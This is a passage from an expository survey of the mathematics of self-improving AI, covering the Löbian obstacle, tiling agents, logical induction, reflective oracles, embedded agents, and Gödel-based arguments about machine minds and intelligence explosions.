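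Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine for the proof searcher is a harder test. The rewrite would free about 50 billion steps over the machine's life. Suppose the solver gets these steps, while the searcher examines the same proofs on the same timetable as before. As long as the solver's extra work does not change what the searcher finds, any later rewrites will be the same whether or not the machine installs the faster subroutine. They cancel out of the comparison even if some are harmful, so the machine only has to prove that the solver benefits from more time.

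If the searcher gets the extra steps, it will reach proofs that the old one would never have examined, and the machine cannot assume in general that the resulting rewrites are good. Finding the same rewrites sooner also helps only if they are good. Schmidhuber's example therefore works when the time saved goes to the solver, but by this argument it does not work when the time goes to more or earlier self-improvement.

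In *AI reflection problem*, one participant noticed that comparing the new design directly with the old one avoids some of the difficulty but, oddly, the machine might then turn itself into an agent that it would not build as a separate machine. Another participant pointed out that Löb's theorem is only one of many things that could stop a Gödel machine from ever rewriting itself. The theorem rules out one general justification for a rewrite, but the machine could still find others.

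### Objections and replies

A common objection is that no realistic AI will choose its actions by proving theorems about them. Yudkowsky agreed when he announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, calling the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a machine is very different from Deep Blue, but anyone who could not describe it would be confused about chess.

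A critic in the same discussion answered that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The critic said one could equally model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people state precisely what it leaves out. His reply justifies studying the obstacle, but it gives no reason to expect that practical systems will run into it.

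The case for proof depends on how small the risk of each rewrite has to be. Fallenstein considered a machine that rewrites itself billions of times. To have a 99% chance that its goals survive a billion rewrites, the average risk per rewrite must be no more than about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot establish so low a risk, especially for a machine that will become far more capable than anything its designers could simulate. A proof that a program has some property on an ideal computer carries no such risk at each step if the axioms are true, and error correction can deal with faulty hardware.

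Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would look first to statistics. Some random processes have strongly correlated failures, so a long series of steps need not be much riskier than a short one. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but thought that most rewrites would still need extreme confidence. Proofs have correlated failures too, because they reduce the risk of each step only by concentrating it in the axioms, and a false axiom can spoil every rewrite that depends on it.

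People also seem to manage without solving the problem. They cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound, yet they learn, change their minds and make plans for their future selves. Fallenstein replied that these changes are tiny compared with redesigning a brain. Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism without, as far as anyone knows, any change to his brain's basic learning algorithms. Fallenstein doubted that a person could make a long series of deep changes to their own brain and keep the same values without computer-checked formal proofs. Nobody has tried this, so human experience does not show whether informal reasoning would be enough.

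*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that every reasoner has to believe, from outside its formal system, that the system's symbols correctly describe the world. This belief was never a theorem, and the reasoner can extend it to anyone else who uses the same system. A commenter objected that the belief has to influence the agent's decisions, so the agent in effect uses a stronger system, made up of the old logic and the belief. It can then trust agents that have only the old logic, but not its equals, which share the belief. The essay's author replied that an agent building a successor needs to trust only the successor's proofs in the old logic, whatever else the successor believes. That is enough if the successor only proves things, but not if it has to use the added belief to approve successors of its own.

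*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the notion of belief instead. Its agents never hold contradictory beliefs, but they do not always know what they know, and Löb's theorem no longer follows. This weaker notion may describe people better than PA does. But it does not help the parent with its original problem, because a machine that acts on checked proofs can always verify that it has proved something.

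*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests giving up proof as the standard. It describes a program that revises its estimates as it sees new arguments, which need not be conclusive. Such a program would trust itself if learning that a good argument exists changed its estimate as much as seeing the argument would. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but the idea is hard to test until someone works out in more detail how such a program would operate.

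## 2013 onward: probability in place of proof, and predictors that must predict themselves

A machine that acts only on proofs cannot in general trust a successor with the same axioms. None of the Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses describes a world that contains the predictor, because every hypothesis is a program and the predictor is incomputable. The predictor also assumes unlimited computation. A self-improving machine, however, is part of the world it has to predict, and much of what it needs to know concerns calculations it has not yet run. Since 2013, researchers have tried to solve these problems by assigning probabilities to statements about a machine's own beliefs and computations.

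### A theory that almost knows its own probabilities

No formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, but Paul Christiano suspected that a theory might adequately describe its own probabilities. At a week-long MIRI workshop in 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that one version of the idea after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed to work, and they announced it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

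Let *P* assign a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about *P*. The group's reflection principle is

if *a* < *P*(*S*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*S*) < *b*") = 1

In words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the theory is certain that it does.

A theory that knew its own probabilities *P* exactly would contradict itself on the sentence *W*: "*P* gives this sentence a probability below 30%." If *P*(*W*) were below 30%, the theory would be certain that *W* is true, so *P*(*W*) would be 1. If *P*(*W*) were 30% or more, the theory would be certain that *W* is false, so *P*(*W*) would be 0. The reflection principle avoids this contradiction by setting *P*(*W*) to exactly 30%. The theory is then certain that *P*(*W*) lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but gives only a 30% probability to *P*(*W*) being slightly under 30%. A fixed-point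 theorem shows that some *P* satisfies the principle for all sentences at once.

The theorem does not provide a way to compute *P*, and according to the announcement, the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it. A participant in the online discussion found another problem. Let *G* be a sentence that is true exactly when *P*(*G*) is below 10%, so that *P*(*G*) is 10%. Option A pays 10 if *G* is false and nothing if *G* is true, so it is worth 9. Option B pays 5. But an agent could be certain that it will choose B and believe that if it chose A, *G* would probably be true. It would then value A at less than 5 and choose B, as it expected. The reflection principle permits this because it does not constrain the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action it is certain it won't take.

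The procrastination paradox also returns. Suppose that at each step an agent presses a button unless *P* gives at least a 99% probability to the agent pressing it at some later step. Let *Lₙ* be the sentence "the agent presses the button at step *n* or later", and suppose that *P*(*Lₙ*) is below 99% for some *n*. Since *Lₙ*₊₁ implies *Lₙ*, *P*(*Lₙ*₊₁) is below 99% too. By the reflection principle, *P* gives probability 1 to this fact, and therefore to the agent pressing the button at step *n*. But then *P*(*Lₙ*) is 1, a contradiction. So *P*(*Lₙ*) is at least 99% for every *n*, and the agent never presses the button. *P* therefore gives a high probability to the existence of a step at which the agent presses the button, although no ordinary number is such a step. Similarly, PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent implies the existence of a number with a property that no ordinary number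 has.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from another MIRI group, presented an algorithm. It started from a flaw in probability theory that Good had recognized in 1950. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation, so the theory cannot represent the uncertainty of someone who has not yet worked out the digit.

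Garrabrant and colleagues model such a reasoner as a market. Each day a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published everything PA can prove in at most *n* characters. The reasoner then sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%.

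Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day *n*, a trader must write its orders within a number of steps limited by some polynomial, such as *n*³. The orders may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a small change in an order.

We judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every assignment of true and false that elementary logic allows, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and every further share brings a sure profit of 50 cents.

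A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "*A* or *B*" but neither *A* nor *B*. Ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the prover has published "*A* or *B*", the shares are worth at least $10 in every truth assignment that remains possible.

A logical inductor is a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit. This requirement relaxes the one in an old argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The limit on computing time is needed because anyone who knows more mathematics than you can find such bets.

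### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has three parts. The first takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose that at price *p* the trader orders 3 − 5*p* shares of a sentence. It would buy three shares at $0, sell two at $1, and do nothing at 60 cents, so the algorithm sets the price to 60 cents. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm charges $1, the most a share can be worth. With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough that the trader can gain at most 2^−*n* dollars on day *n*, and therefore at most $1 over all days.

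This is why orders have to be continuous. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" and a trader that buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The trader profits at every price, so no price would stop it.

The second part enforces budgets by scaling down a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than *b* dollars in any assignment still possible.

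The third part combines all the traders into one firm. A program lists every polynomial-time trader, and on day *n* the firm uses the first *n* of them. The firm includes trader number *k* with every budget *b*, scaling the orders by 2^−(*k*+*b*), so its losses never exceed $2. If any trader on the list could make unlimited gains with limited losses, so could the firm. But each day the algorithm uses the first part to choose prices against the firm, so the firm never gains more than $1, and therefore no trader can exploit the market.

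Like Solomonoff's predictor, the algorithm gives weights to an infinite list of programs and uses evidence to choose among them. But these programs are traders, which do not have to predict anything. If *A* and "not not *A*" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, whatever *A* means.

### What a logical inductor learns about proofs

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each particular input *n* by working through the run, even if that takes far more than *n* days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-*n* price of the sentence about input *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount and wait for the proofs. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long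 their proofs are. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the inductor also learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%.

In one such sequence, the *n*th sentence is "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols", where *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by checking all proofs up to that length, so the day-*n* price of the *n*th sentence approaches $1. The result extends to stronger consistent systems, such as set theory if it is consistent. A naive program that assumed every system was consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent systems, if a program can list them efficiently, long before the prover reaches their contradictions.

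This partly answers the problem of the parent machine and the reactor. If the child proved an action safe and the reactor then overheated, the child's proof and a step-by-step record of the overheating would together give a contradiction in their formal system. If both fit within *f*(*n*) symbols, a parent that is 99.9% sure that no contradiction is that short can be almost as sure that the action will not cause overheating in that time. A proof-based parent could reach the same conclusion by checking every proof of that length, but this would take longer than the reactor will last, whereas the inductor can gain confidence without the check.

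The inductor never becomes certain of the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent", however, because its price for any sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute settles strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its shares could be worth any amount, because the sentence might still be true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can also become certain of every true general statement by seeing enough examples.

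### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns its own prices. For sentences of the form "this sentence's price on day *n* is below 80 cents", its prices approach 80 cents. They end up so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can reliably tell which side they will fall on.

The self-trust theorem concerns later prices. Roughly, it states that

*P*(*S* today, given that the later price of *S* is above *p*) is at least about *p*

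Suppose an inductor gives a conjecture a probability of 20%. If it learned that its probability for the conjecture would be above 95% next year, it would raise its current probability to at least about 95%. Löb's theorem rules out a general counterpart to this in PA.

Taken literally, the rough statement is false. Let *S* be "next year's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learns that the price will be 50 cents or more, it should conclude that *S* is false, however high that price is. The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with one that takes effect gradually around *p*. This lets the inductor rely on its later prices in ordinary cases and still depart from them where a tiny difference in price decides whether a sentence is true.

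*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, states that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust is in the same algorithm after more days of computation, so trust in a successor that sets its beliefs by a different algorithm would need a separate argument.

### Beating Solomonoff's predictor in the limit

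To use a logical inductor as an ordinary predictor, we add new symbols to the language, one for each bit of data, about which the axioms say nothing. For any text of bits *x*, let *P*∞(*x*) be the limiting price of the sentence that the data begin with *x*. Then there is a constant *C* above 0 such that

*P*∞(*x*) ≥ *C* × *M*(*x*)

for every *x*, where *M* is the universal prior. By the dominance argument, the total loss of *P*∞ can exceed that of *M* by only a fixed number of points.

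No such bound holds in the other direction. *P*∞ gives positive probability to data that list which sentences are true according to a complete, consistent extension of PA. *M* cannot do this. If it did, a machine fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such a list, because programs can approximate *M* from below, and logicians have shown that this is impossible. The argument does not apply to *P*∞, because its approximations can move down as well as up.

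A computable process thus approaches a predictor that is in one respect better than Solomonoff's. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because only the limiting prices have this advantage. A predictor that uses the prices of day *n* to predict the *n*th bit is computable, so some computable sequence still defeats it.

### No guarantee for today

If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because a mistake on one day cannot give any trader unlimited profits. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about its prices on any particular day.

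No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could give a timetable for every provable sentence, with a day after which the price stays above 99 cents, another after which it stays above 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable sentence stays away from $1 in the limit, so it would eventually be below the level its timetable requires. We could then find out whether PA proves a given sentence by searching for a proof while checking the price against the timetable. But no program can decide provability in PA for every sentence.

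The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by trying combinations of fractions one after another and checking each against every relevant assignment of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them with Solomonoff's theory instead of with working software. Nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on one urgent question, and nothing guarantees that it gives sensible answers about what would follow from a statement already known to be false. An agent comparing actions may need such answers about the ones it will not take. A machine deciding today whether to install a rewrite would get a probability from a logical inductor, but no theorem establishes how far the machine can rely on it.

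### An oracle for questions about itself

Another line of work keeps Hutter's ideal agents and gives them access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can do what no computer can. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that toss coins, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The program may consult the same oracle, even about itself.

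Suppose a program *T* asks an oracle whether *T* outputs 1 with a probability above 30%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, *T* never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong.
- If it always answers no, *T* always outputs 1, so the answer is again wrong.
- If it answers yes 70% of the time, *T* outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time.

The last case is consistent because the rules allow random answers when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. Other questions about *T* have definite answers. The oracle always answers yes when asked whether the probability is above 29%, and always no when asked whether it is above 31%. Its randomness plays the same role as the small uncertainty in the reflection principle and the continuous orders in logical induction.

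Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to model games in which each agent treats the other players as ordinary parts of its environment, whereas classical game theory lists the players separately from everything else. The agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so in equilibrium both players choose at random, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

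Players who do not know one another's strategies must learn them. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that practical programs often assume an opponent chooses with fixed probabilities and estimate those probabilities from past play. When two such programs play each other, each changes its play as it learns, which violates the other's assumption, and their behavior may never settle.

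A Bayesian player avoids the problem if its prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Two ordinary AIXI agents don't meet it, because each considers only computable environments and the other agent is not computable. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein solved the problem by using as hypotheses all programs that can consult a reflective oracle. An agent that averages over these hypotheses can use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of its actions, choosing at random between equally good ones. The agent is therefore itself a program that can consult the oracle, so other agents of the same kind include it among their hypotheses.

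The thesis proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, as are the predictions of Solomonoff's method. An agent with a grain of truth can still be wrong about the actions it avoids, so AIXI's problem with exploration remains.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The 2016 agents have other agents in their worlds, but each still treats its own choices as coming from outside its world. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with worlds that contain other agents. The work was done at Google, with Hutter among the collaborators. Its agents consider "universes", each of which is a program for the environment and the agent together. Such an agent learns about itself in the same way as it learns about everything else, by comparing each universe's predictions with what it observes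 and does.

This changes what an agent can infer from its own choices. Suppose two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does, so classical game theory recommends it. But an agent that thinks its copy is 90% likely to choose as it does expects 2.7 points from cooperating and only 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

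Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because the agent's choice is evidence about its copy's choice but does not cause it. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that are part of the world they predict, and argue that it follows from preferring short programs. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to contain the agent's code only once, so it is shorter than one that specifies two unrelated agents. They prove that under a universal prior of this kind, an agent's behavior always carries some information about its environment. The amount may be small, though, and cooperating benefits an agent only if it is more than slightly similar to the other agent.

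With reflective oracles, these agents also have a grain of truth, so their predictions of themselves and one another converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, the agents' behavior approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes, and a machine considering its first successor has never built one before. Their construction builds partly on 2025 work on the grain-of-truth problem by Cole Wyeth, Hutter and others.

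### Tiling without proofs

None of these results shows that an agent would leave its own design alone. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent design tiles. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport offer the first steps towards such a proof for agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance.

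Ordinary agents that update on evidence can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor will toss a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that updates can only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to modify itself so that it pays on heads. An agent that uses updateless decision theory pays without being modified, because it chooses the action that looks best under its original prior.

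In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset, covering every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equivalent without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. They consider this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in advance and never has to trust anyone, which sidesteps the problem of Vingean reflection. A realistic agent also cannot plan that much.

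Another version chooses each action only when the agent needs it, which can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now. Such an agent would prefer to modify itself to always choose green, so any tiling theorem has to exclude these cases by assumption.

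The main theorem considers an agent that can force a particular choice on its later self. Suppose that on Monday it can bind itself to sell some shares on Friday. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Binding itself is worth exactly as much as acting normally on Monday and then choosing freely to sell on Friday.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of choices for Monday and Friday.
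3. The agent does not know what it will choose on Friday, but it expects that choice to be worth at least as much as Friday's part of the best pair.
4. The agent knows that it will use the same decision rule on Friday, and it is certain that the rule will select that part of the best pair.

The agent therefore never expects to do strictly better by binding itself than by leaving Friday's choice open. Step 1 again assumes that only behavior matters, and step 4 assumes that the choices do not conflict as they did with the buttons. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes only one later choice and causes no further modifications.

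Demski and colleagues call the results "mathematical sketches" and consider the limits on self-modification severe. They are especially doubtful about step 3, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent's estimate of how good a decision will be must be as accurate before it makes the decision as after. The proof also needs an agent that can calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises the self-reference problems that the 2013 reflection principle addressed.

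Under this assumption about behavior, the agents in these theorems find the best action according to their beliefs without using any time or memory, so a rewrite that only makes them think faster has no value to them. The theorems therefore don't cover the Gödel machine's simplest useful rewrite, a faster subroutine. They show at most that an agent would keep a decision rule it already carries out perfectly.

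Logical induction is the natural way to add limits on computation, but it fits badly with updateless decisions. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost arbitrary. The inductor also assigns prices to only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that fully describes its later prices is too long to be included. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification addresses the second problem by extending the prices to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would allow a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power, which they expect to be more realistic "if still woefully unrealistic".

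## Do the theorems rule out machine minds or an intelligence explosion?

Since 1961, several writers have argued from Gödel's theorems, or from related results about programs, that machines cannot equal human minds or cannot keep improving themselves. Most of these arguments concern limits on what a machine or its designer can prove. The only limits on how capable a machine can become are the information and physical resources available to it and, for some tasks, the existence of a best possible solution. These limits leave a great deal of room for machines to improve.

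### Lucas, Penrose and the machine's Gödel sentence

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He treats a machine as a formal system whose theorems are all the statements the machine could ever produce as true. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence *G*. But people who follow Gödel's proof, he argues, can see that *G* is true.

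An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, or even give the machine a routine that keeps adding new Gödel sentences. Lucas answers that the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time this way. Lucas thinks one is enough, because anyone who claims that a mind is a machine must say which machine, and a single difference between the mind and that machine refutes the claim.

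The weak point is the assumption that people can see that *G* is true. Gödel proved that *G* is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To do better, a person would have to know that the machine is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and Rucker (2020) considers Putnam's essay to still be the best counterargument.

Anyone who could recognize every consistent system could solve the halting problem for every program, and nobody has shown that people can do this. Given any program, we can add to PA the axiom that the program never halts. If the program does halt, PA can prove it by reproducing the run, so the new system is inconsistent. If the program never halts, the axiom is true and the new system is consistent.

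Lucas needs to recognize the consistency only of the machine that supposedly models him, and he argues that he may assert his own consistency. He reasons that people contradict themselves but withdraw the contradictions as mistakes, whereas every statement can be proved in an inconsistent system. However, a willingness to correct mistakes does not guarantee consistency. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

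The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later based a similar argument on the halting problem. Suppose a program *A* contains every method mathematicians have for showing that programs never halt, and that *A* halts only when these methods show that the program it is examining never halts. We can write a program *D* that does exactly what *A* does when it examines *D*. If *A* halted, *D* would halt too, and *A* would be wrong. So if *A* is never wrong, *D* runs forever. We have just shown this, but *A* cannot. The argument works only if we know that *A* is never wrong, so mathematicians might still be using a program that they cannot identify, or whose correctness they cannot show.

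Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, had already worked out this possibility in detail. Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Godel*, shows that three statements about a person and a machine cannot all be true:

- The person can prove that the machine's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that all the machine's theorems are among the things the person can prove.
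- The machine can prove everything that follows from what the person can prove.

Like Lucas, Benacerraf assumes that people can prove only truths. A person who knew that they could prove all of a machine's theorems could then prove that the machine is consistent. If the machine could prove whatever the person can, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. One way to avoid this contradiction is to suppose that the person is a machine but doesn't know its program. As Benacerraf puts it, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

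In an appendix, Benacerraf casts doubt even on this modest result. Let *S* be the sentence "I cannot prove *S*". If I could prove *S*, it would be true, so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove *S*. But this reasoning is itself a proof of *S*. The assumption that I can prove only truths, combined with an informal idea of proof, thus leads to a contradiction without Gödel's theorems.

A self-improving machine can determine which machine it is by reading its own code. It cannot prove that all its theorems are true, as the Löbian obstacle also implies, but the lack of such a proof does not make it worse at playing chess or designing computer chips.

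Gödel's 1951 conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that people can never solve. If some machine could prove exactly what people can ever prove in arithmetic, its Gödel sentence would be true, but people could never prove it. The logician Roman Kossak writes that Gödel believed both alternatives but saw no way to prove either, although according to other accounts he denied that such unsolvable problems exist. Kossak also writes that logicians have thoroughly analyzed the arguments of Lucas and Penrose and rejected them.

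Even if Lucas were right, an intelligence explosion would still be possible. He grants that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect and that the question they fail on is rather trivial. He also accepts that a sufficiently complicated device might acquire a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine. Good's explosion only requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, and designing machines doesn't require recognizing a Gödel sentence as true.

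### Good's reply

Two years after publishing his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good answered Lucas in *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 1967), pointing out that constructing a Gödel sentence is a mechanical task. A second computer could take over the person's role, so the person's victory is "a hollow one". Repeating the construction gives a series of ever stronger programs, and one further program can combine all their results. This program corresponds to the ordinal ω, and the construction can continue to ω + 1 and beyond.

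The contest between person and machine then becomes one of naming larger ordinals. Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could go as far as any person. Somebody could program any method Lucas described for going further, and without such a description he had not made a case.

Lucas replied in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* that he had proposed a matching game, not a contest over who is superior. His opponent names a machine as the equal of a particular person, and Lucas refutes that claim. In this game, Good's second computer is just another machine to refute.

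This is a fair account of the 1961 argument, but Lucas still has to recognize that each machine is consistent. In the later rounds, he has to recognize whether a program correctly describes an ordinal. No program can do this in every case, and Lucas gives no reason to think people can.

### What a closed program can gain

A different argument holds that a machine cannot improve itself without outside help because a program cannot create information from nothing. It is based on a correct theorem. Let *p* be a deterministic program that receives no input, and let *s* be the contents of its memory after *t* steps. Anyone can reproduce *s* from *p*, the number *t* and a fixed instruction to run *p* for *t* steps and print the memory. Therefore

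*K*(*s*) ≤ |*p*| + log₂ *t* + 2 log₂ log₂ *t* + *c*

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits and the constant *c* covers the fixed instruction. Writing *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, and the third term covers the cost of marking where *t* ends.

Suppose *p* has a million bits and runs for a billion years at 10^18 steps per second, about 3 × 10^34 steps in all. The complexity of its memory can then exceed a million bits by only about 130 bits plus *c*.

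Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a version of this result by Matt Mahoney. If each version of a program writes the next without outside help, the first version and the number *n* are enough to reconstruct the *n*th, so the complexity of the *n*th version grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

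But a program can become much more capable without becoming much more complex. A short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, although this would take far too long. With enough time and memory, it could store the best move for every position in a table and then play perfectly without delay. The table would add almost nothing to the program's complexity, because the short program determines every entry. Programmers have computed such tables for all chess positions with up to seven pieces.

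Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that a program cannot intentionally make itself able to solve a problem that it could not solve before. If the program rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. The proof uses "could" so broadly that a child who will become a mathematician can already prove difficult theorems. It also ignores time. A program that needs a second for problems that used to take it a year has improved in practice.

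The bound does restrict one capability, general prediction. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be complex, so a closed program cannot build one much more general than its own length allows. But machines need such predictors only for sequences that are infeasible to compute.

Most real machines also receive data. Each bit of data can raise the bound by one bit, so the bound hardly restricts a program that reads 10^15 bits of text, pictures and experimental results. Coin tosses raise the bound just as quickly, but they carry no information about the world. A file of ten billion random bits is more complex than any chess program that fits on a CD, but it cannot play chess. A program can use random bits to generate new designs, but it still needs a way to tell which are good.

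*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses a version of the argument based on experience. Many AI researchers thought it a fallacy that a machine could improve itself without limit, because every program built to do so, including Eurisko, had eventually stopped improving. Hall replies that Solomonoff's predictor can find any regularity in data, and that nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations to it. He infers that no theorem can limit learning machines to a fixed level. This is reasonable as a claim about which designs are possible, but a particular machine may lack the data or the time to find them.

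### Rice's theorem and the choice of a successor

A machine may need to predict how a successor it builds will behave, but Rice's theorem rules out a test that answers such questions for every program. Suppose a test could determine whether any proposed successor would ever delete its backups. For any program *P*, we could then propose a successor that runs *P* in isolation and deletes the backups if *P* halts. Applying the test to this successor would determine whether *P* halts, so the test would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

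Yampolskiy applies the theorem to a machine that searches all possible programs and must test each one for a property such as high intelligence. He accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this problem. For example, a designer can make every command pass through a short filter that blocks the deletion of backups. If nothing can change or bypass the filter, proving that the filter works is enough to show that the program can't delete backups, however complicated the rest of it is.

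A machine that accepts only successors with a proof may miss the best designs. Rice's theorem concerns tests that classify every program correctly, but a designer needs only one good program that passes, so the theorem does not determine how much worse the accepted designs would be.

Yampolskiy lists other difficulties that even carefully designed programs face. One successor may be better at chess and another at poker, which makes it hard to say which is more intelligent. Nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the tester's own level. Bugs that do no immediate harm may accumulate over generations, as mutations do, until the system fails.

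Some tests do work on a more capable successor. A chess program's losses to its successor can show that the successor is stronger, and checking the factors a successor finds for a large number is much easier than finding them. But a test cannot reveal a bug that matters only in a situation nobody has tried.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a machine might be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. Such a machine could still improve itself, because not every improvement requires complete self-knowledge. It could speed up one subroutine without understanding the rest, and human engineers regularly improve products that no single engineer fully understands.

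### Alexander's ordinal measure

Good used ordinals to defend machines against Lucas's argument, and Samuel Alexander uses them to question Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander imagines an agent in an empty room that does nothing but state facts forever. The agent knows only truths, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and a program could list everything it knows.

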